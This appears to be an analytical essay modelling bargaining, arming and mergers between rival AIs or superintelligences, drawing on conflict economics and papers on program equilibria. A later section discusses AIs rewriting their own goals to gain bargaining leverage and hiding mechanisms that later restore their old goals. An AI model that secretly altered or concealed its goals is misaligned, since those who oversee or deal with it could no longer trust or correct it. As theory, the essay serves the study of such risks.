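*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) puts this problem at the center of a two-phase model. In the first phase, two AIs can make credible commitments, open or close the channels through which they learn about each other's commitments, and prepare in other ways. This phase ends when each knows which program the other has committed to. In the second phase, the programs bargain. If their demands are compatible, the AIs divide the resource. Otherwise, each AI does what its program prescribes for a failed negotiation, which may mean fighting.

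A program in this model can respond to what it reads. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other will eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Two such programs would split the resource evenly, but a program that would provably give in would get nothing against either of them.

An AI may also refuse to look at its rival's commitments. If side 2 knows that side 1 will read a commitment to a high demand and adapt to it, side 2 has a reason to make one quickly. Side 1 can remove that reason by not reading side 2's commitments until its own program is ready. But side 2 may do the same, and both may then commit to demands that can't be met together.

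Suppose side 1 can commit to demanding either 100 or 120, and doesn't know whether side 2 will insist on 100 or accept 80. Demanding 120 gains side 1 an extra 20 if side 2 accepts 80. If side 2 insists on 100, both sides arm and side 1 loses 33. The higher demand is worth the risk if side 1 thinks side 2 is more than 62.5% likely to accept 80. If both sides believe this of each other and both are wrong, they incur the whole arming loss even though they can make perfectly binding promises.

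A program equilibrium rules out this mistake by assumption, since each side's program must be the best reply to the other's. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that AIs will reach an equilibrium, or that they will have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments before the first phase ends. That seems right for rivals who meet only once. They can't learn each other's demands from earlier rounds, and greater intelligence may not help either side predict a decision that depends on its own choice.

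Communication could help rivals settle on the same agreement. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property sale in which buyer and seller can each sign any of many contracts, but the sale takes effect only if they sign the same one. They would probably fail if they couldn't talk, but non-binding talk is usually enough. The comparison is probably too favorable, though, because rivals competing for a large prize have more reason to hold out than to sign quickly.

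The sides could also make a clash less damaging. A reader of DiGiovanni's post suggests commitments that punish the other side only slightly for taking too much. In the reader's example, both sides commit to getting 51% and each ends up with 47%. In a division of 200 units, each would get 94, compared with 67 from arming. Alternatively, both programs could include a clause that applies only when their demands clash, and divides the butter according to the forecast of what arming would bring. Neither side would need to build guns, but the clause would also remove most of the penalty for demanding too much, so the sides would probably end up relying on it and arguing about the forecast.

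### What escape from arming requires

For two rivals to avoid the whole arming loss, all of the following have to be true:

- **They bind themselves before they buy guns.** Guns they have already bought are a sunk cost.
- **The promise covers everything that could make a gun.** This includes copies, successors and hidden factories as well as the agent that signs.
- **Each side can see that the other is bound.** A promise that the rival can't observe gives it no reason to disarm. In the example, a 60–75% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough.
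- **The promise lasts.** It has to hold until the division is complete, and for as long afterwards as either side could gain by seizing the other's share. A merger would satisfy this condition permanently.
- **They can agree on a forecast.** A side with a hidden advantage must be able to get credit for it without losing it.
- **Their demands are compatible.** If each side binds itself to more than the other will give, both end up with 67 or less.
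- **Both want what the contract saves.** An agent that mainly wants its rival to lose may prefer the guns.

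## Finding the arming that comes before any agreement

Rivals who can commit to a merger may still have no contract covering the guns they buy before it. The merger ends arming from the day it takes effect, but each side knows that the guns it holds on that day will help determine its permanent share.

### What a merger costs beforehand

Suppose two equal sides contest a prize S in each of two periods. Guns last one period, and the sides split the surplus from avoiding war. If they settle each period separately, and a war would decide only that period's prize, each side buys φmS/4 guns per period.

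Now suppose they merge in the first period, which fixes their shares of both prizes, and that they would fight a single war for both prizes if the talks failed. With a weight of λ on the second period, the two prizes are worth (1 + λ)S today, so each side buys

G = φm(1 + λ)S/4

all at once. Two separate settlements cost φmS/4 now and λ times as much later, which adds up to the same amount. With S = 100, φ = 0.5 and λ = m = 1, each side spends 12.5 in each period if they settle twice and 25 in the first period if they merge. Either way, it ends with 75 instead of 100. The merger moves the loss forward and doesn't remove it.

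The result depends on what the sides would do without a merger:

| What happens without a deal | Guns each if they settle twice | Guns each if they merge at once |
|---|---|---|
| A war decides one period's prize, but failed merger talks lead to a war for both | 25 | 25 |
| A war in the first period eliminates the loser | 37.5 | 25 |
| Failed merger talks lead back to separate settlements, and a war decides one period's prize | 25 | 12.5 |

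In the second row, a war removes the loser for good, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume. First-period guns then threaten the rival's share of both prizes, even if the sides plan to settle in both periods. Each side buys 25 guns in the first period and 12.5 more in the second, and a merger saves the second purchase. With three periods, a merger would save 37.5 of the 75 guns each side would otherwise buy. This row seems the most plausible for superintelligent rivals, since the loser of a war between them might not survive.

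In the third row, first-period guns don't affect the second prize, so each side buys only the guns it needs to bargain over the first. Without a contract limiting arms, the best way for rivals to reduce arming before a merger is therefore to make a binding agreement about what happens if the talks fail. If they could rule out a war for everything, they would have less reason to arm for the talks.

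### Durable guns, rising costs and limited budgets

If guns last for both periods, each side buys 25 at the start whether it expects to merge or to settle twice, so merging changes neither the amount nor the timing of arming. But a merged agent might be able to turn some of the guns into something useful. Suppose it could recover half of the resources spent on them, while a war would use them up. Each side would then buy 33 guns instead of 25, because it shares in whatever the merged agent recovers, but its loss would fall to about 17. How much the merged agent could recover depends on what the guns are. Garfinkel and Skaperdas count castles and siege machines as capital that competes with productive capital, and a castle is hard to turn into anything else.

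So far, every gun has cost the same, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas think it might be more reasonable to assume that each one costs more than the last. If G guns cost G²/25, each side spends 6.25 per period on separate settlements, or 12.5 on a merger. Rising costs halve the loss in both cases, but the merger is still no cheaper. It would be cheaper only if the cost of each additional gun rose more and more steeply, as it might when weapons factories approach full capacity.

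A tight budget can also make a merger cheaper. If each side has only 15 to spend before merging and can't borrow against its future share, each loses 15 instead of 25. But if only one side is short of money, it may prefer to wait. Suppose the poorer side can spend 9 per period and the richer side can spend as much as it likes. In a merger, the richer side buys 21 guns and nets 99, while the poorer side nets 71. If they settle twice, the richer side nets 83 and the poorer side 74. The merger gives the two sides 12 more in total but leaves the poorer side worse off.

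### Paying for a better forecast

Rivals could try to avoid these purchases by basing the weights on who would win a war, without either side arming for one. The LessWrong entry *value handshakes* quotes Alexander's suggestion that two superintelligences could both predict the winner beforehand, which would make fighting unnecessary. But a side can spend resources on changing the prediction without building any weapons, for example by designing better ones, moving its factories to safer places, or studying its rival's weaknesses.

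Suppose the sides divide a prize of 100, with φ = 0.5 and m = 1. Let h be side 1's chance of winning an evenly armed war, and let it equal side 1's share of the total groundwork. The sides sign an arms contract that gives each its forecast payoff from an armed settlement plus half the savings. Side 1 then gets 25 + 50h.

Groundwork therefore affects the division exactly as guns would have, and each side spends 12.5 on it. The contract saves each side the 12.5 it would also have spent on guns, but that is only half of the loss. If groundwork had less effect on the odds, the sides would spend less on it.

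This loss arises whenever the forecast depends on something a side can still change before signing. The natural remedy is to assess both sides' strength as of a past date. A side that has since grown stronger could reject the old assessment, arm, and settle based on its current strength. In the example, an even split is still better for that side than arming unless it would now win more than 71% of wars in which both sides are equally armed. Both sides can therefore still accept an old assessment after moderate changes in strength, but not after large ones.

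Forecasts can also penalize productivity. In the guns-versus-butter model, the less productive side wins more often, and a contract based on that model's forecast gives that side the same advantage. Suppose two sides with equal productivity would each get 100 units of butter. If side 1 doubled its productivity before signing, their total would rise from 200 to 300, but side 1 would get only 137 and side 2 would get 163. Side 1 would turn down the improvement if it required 40 units of butter, because its own share would rise by only 37 even though the total would rise by 100.

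The loss can be worse without a contract, because a side may then turn down even a free improvement. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that the innovator expects to lose some of the gains to others and expects its rivals to arm more heavily relative to itself. Gonzalez (2005), in *Insecure Property and Technological Backwardness*, finds that this can happen even if few resources are diverted to conflict. Two rivals might therefore own very few guns and still have lost a great deal by not building machines.

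A related distortion affects what people choose to produce. Gonzalez's *The use of coercion in society* models a two-sector economy in which people simultaneously choose a sector and whether to produce or prey on producers. The more productive sector attracts relatively more predators and is less secure, while the less productive one attracts relatively more producers. By the same logic, a rival might prefer work that is hard to seize over work that is worth more.

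The best reply is to fix the weights before either side chooses its technology. The problem disappears after a merger because the merged agent gains from anything that makes its resources more productive.

### Arming before contact, and before anyone can verify a promise

A side can't sign an arms contract with a rival it hasn't met. In another of Gonzalez's models, people divide their time between producing, protecting what they have made and taking from others. If protecting and taking are equally effective and m is 1, they spend half their time on those two activities combined. When a meeting is certain, they do this whether they choose before or after they are matched with a rival, so not having met yet is no reason to arm less.

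Rivals should arm less when they are less likely to meet. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models two countries that choose how many guns to build before they know whether a dispute will arise. If none does, each keeps its own output and the guns are worthless. Two equal countries with 100 units of resources apiece each build 50 guns if a dispute is certain and 20 if its chance is 40%. The same calculation applies to two civilizations that might one day meet. If the chance of meeting were 40%, each would build 20 guns, even if it turned out to be alone.

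The only real remedy is for the sides to make contact earlier, for example by sending messages ahead of their fleets. Earlier contact saves whatever they haven't yet spent on arming, provided they can make binding agreements by message.

Rivals who have met may still have to wait until they can verify each other's promises. Suppose a new prize of 100 arrives every period, and each period there is a 10% chance that a verifiable merger becomes possible. The sides buy their guns before they know whether it has. A merger would fix their shares of the current prize and all later ones, and if the talks fail, they fight a war for everything. With λ = 0.9, φ = 0.5 and m = 1, each side buys about 24 guns per period while it waits, compared with 12.5 if a merger were never possible.

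The wait eventually ends, and each side's total spending, with later periods weighted by λ, averages 125, exactly what it would spend if it settled separately forever. The prospect of a merger makes the rivals arm more heavily at first and saves them nothing on average. They would do better to adopt a cruder agreement in the meantime, such as a limit on weapons too large to hide. A limit that held each side to 10 guns would save more than half of the spending during the wait.

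A deal reached after rivals have armed can still save a lot if war would require much more spending. In Schaller and Skaperdas's model, equal rivals competing for a prize of 100 with α = 0.5 each invest 12.5 before bargaining and would spend another 25 on fighting. A settlement saves the 25 but does not recover the 12.5.

Another reason to make deals early is that some agreements benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Forethought, which studies how the world might handle a rapid transition to advanced AI, makes this point in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). One of its examples is an agreement to share power, made before anyone knows who will end up most powerful. The newsletter version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, adds that the expected gain from such a deal shrinks over time.

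When both sides are risk-averse, they can have less to gain from settling if the odds are lopsided. Suppose each side values an amount at its square root, and the winner of a fight takes a prize of 100. At even odds, each side would accept 25 for certain instead of fighting, which leaves 50 to share. At 90–10 odds, the stronger side needs at least 81 and the weaker side at least 1, which leaves only 18.

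An early deal would also remove the reason to spend resources on improving the odds. But Forethought worries that people might commit to hugely consequential terms before they are wise enough, and suggests limiting how much anyone can stake. A reader of the newsletter raises the more basic objection that the side that ends up stronger may not honor the deal. An early deal therefore still needs binding commitments, and makes them more valuable.

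### Capacity that serves both production and war

The arming loss is the difference between what a side builds and what it would have built if strength didn't matter. It doesn't include the whole cost of power plants, mines and computers, because these can serve peaceful purposes as well as military ones.

Suppose each side can build a factory that makes 100 units of butter, or one that makes 90 but could also produce weapons. If only one side has the convertible kind, it gets 60% of their combined butter, or 114 units, compared with 100 if both had built the ordinary kind. The other side gets 76, so it would rather have a convertible factory too. Both sides therefore build convertible factories and get 90 each. Each has lost 10 units, the difference in output between the two kinds of factory. If the convertible factory had also made more butter, neither side would have lost anything.

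A ban on dual-use capacity would usually lose more than it saved. It would be better to choose weights that don't depend on which kind of factory a side has. Weights could be based on total resources, which don't rise when a side turns resources into guns, but this can cause a different distortion. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources, and they also have to divide 200 units that nobody owns yet. If they divide these in proportion to the resources each side already has, acquiring one more unit brings a side that unit plus half a unit of the unowned resources. A side would therefore give up as much as 1.5 units of value to acquire something worth 1. For example, it might strip a planet that it would otherwise have left for later.

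The sides can avoid this if each keeps the value of what it brought and they divide the unowned resources by a rule they fixed in advance.

A side may also refuse to share dual-use technology. In the model of Camacho and colleagues, better dual-use technology lets a country produce both guns and butter more effectively. Suppose the leader can make 100 units of either, the laggard can make 20, a dispute is certain and m is 1. The laggard puts everything into guns and ends with 29 units of butter, while the leader builds 29 guns and ends with 42 units of butter. If the laggard's capacity rises to 30, it puts the extra into guns. It then ends with 32 units of butter and the leader with 35, so their combined butter falls from 71 to about 68.

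The leader would therefore withhold the technology even if sharing it cost nothing. It would gain from sharing only if the technology raised the laggard's capacity above 68. If the laggard reached 100, each side would end with 50. Camacho and colleagues accordingly find that the leader is most likely to block a transfer when the gap is wide and the laggard can absorb little of the technology. They also find some support for this in cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018. During conflict, transfers from leaders to laggards were less frequent than other transfers when the gap was wide and the laggard could absorb little of the technology. Their measure of conflict, sanctions, is rough.

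Two rivals who planned to merge could have the same reason to hold back useful knowledge until their shares were final. If they fixed the shares first, both would want to disclose that knowledge.

### Changing one's goals to get better terms

An AI might be able to improve its terms without building anything, by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI would usually do this only if it expects the change to serve its old goals, cares how other agents treat it, and has goals that they can at least partly observe. For example, an AI that has to split $100 with another might give itself an intense dislike of receiving less than $80. If the other AI sees this and has no such dislike, it will probably accept $20. If both make the same change, they get nothing.

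Other changes make an AI a more attractive ally. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with the same technology competing, without coordinating, for resources they need to survive. Falling slightly behind is fatal. Each AI can gain an edge by giving more weight to whatever wins other AIs over and less to its original goals. The survivors end up with nearly the same goals, and an AI that started out wanting paperclips ends up caring very little about paperclips.

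Here the rivals arm by changing their goals instead of building weapons, and a simple contest suggests how far they would go without the threat of extinction. Suppose two rivals divide a prize of 100 in proportion to the weight each has moved away from its original goals. Each moves a third of its weight and, judged by its original goals, ends with 33 instead of 50. With a very large number of rivals, the fraction each moves approaches a half. In this example, then, competition alone leaves much of the original goals intact. Miller and colleagues' more extreme result comes from assuming that any AI that holds back will die.

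An AI can also change its goals without sacrificing much of what it originally valued. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips gives itself a strong aversion to breaking promises. If it would rarely have gained by breaking them, it still spends almost all of its resources on paperclips. The loss is large only when the new goals use resources that would have served the old ones.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the AIs could agree to limit how much weight each may move. Cheating would be difficult because a change brings no advantage unless somebody can see it, but an AI might reveal a forbidden change to just one neighbor.

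The other safeguard is for an AI to accept a change to its goals only if the change serves all of its past goals as well as its present ones. Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI each adopt a half-and-half mixture of their goals. They then meet a stronger AI that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and will fight them unless they adopt its goals. Giving in may be worthwhile under the mixed goals because it leads to so many thumbtacks, but the safeguard would prevent it because giving in is a disaster under the original paperclip goal.

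However, it wouldn't stop the competition for survival. If an AI would otherwise die, changing its goals would serve even the original ones, as long as the change left a few paperclips. In that case, only the agreed limit would help.

Distrust uses up further resources, because an AI could hide a mechanism that later restores its old goals, and potential partners would look for one. The AI itself might also search for a mechanism its earlier self had left, since returning to its old goals would be a loss by the standards of its new ones. Rivals could reduce the resources used on these searches by building a new joint agent from a design that both had inspected, instead of modifying the old agents.

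### More than two rivals, and contests inside a merger

With more than two rivals, some may join forces against the others. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model this as a contest in two stages. Groups first compete for a prize, and then the members of the winning group compete with one another over how to divide it. For four equal rivals and a prize of 100, with m = 1, their formulas give:

| Grouping | Spent between groups | Spent inside the winning group | Average left for each rival | Left for each if members can bind themselves to equal shares |
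|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate rivals | 75 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Two pairs | 12.5 | 50 | 9.4 | 18.8 |
| All four together | 0 | 75 | 6.3 | 25 |

The pairs spend little on fighting each other because each member pays the full cost of its own guns but expects to keep only a quarter of the prize's value if its pair wins. The rest goes to its partner or is spent on the contest between them. A single group of four saves nothing if its members then fight over the prize as hard as they would have separately.

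Pairs may also be hard to hold together. If one pair splits up, its two former members each compete alone against the remaining pair, whose members no longer find it worth spending anything. The two loners spend 25 each and net 25 on average, up from 9.4. But the remaining pair then has a strong reason to split up too, which would leave all four rivals with 6.3 each. Rivals who look that far ahead might stay in their pairs. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that with three rivals, no grouping is stable unless an alliance has some advantage in fighting.

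A complete merger of all four would end the contest between groups, but it would end the contest inside the merged agent only if nothing there could still change the weights. For instance, parts contributed by different rivals might compete for computing power or try to influence how the agent interprets an ambiguous goal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent this internal contest with μ, the fraction of the division that depends on it, while the members share the rest equally. The table assumes that μ is 1. If μ were 0.2, the four would spend 15 on the contest inside the group instead of 75.

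In this example, a merger of all four wastes less than two pairs do whenever μ is below two thirds. That threshold may be too high. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a model that also includes production, in which smaller groups tended to leave everyone better off even when groups settled their internal disputes well. The safest course for the rivals would be to fix the weights and remove every part's ability to alter them before any rival hands over its resources.
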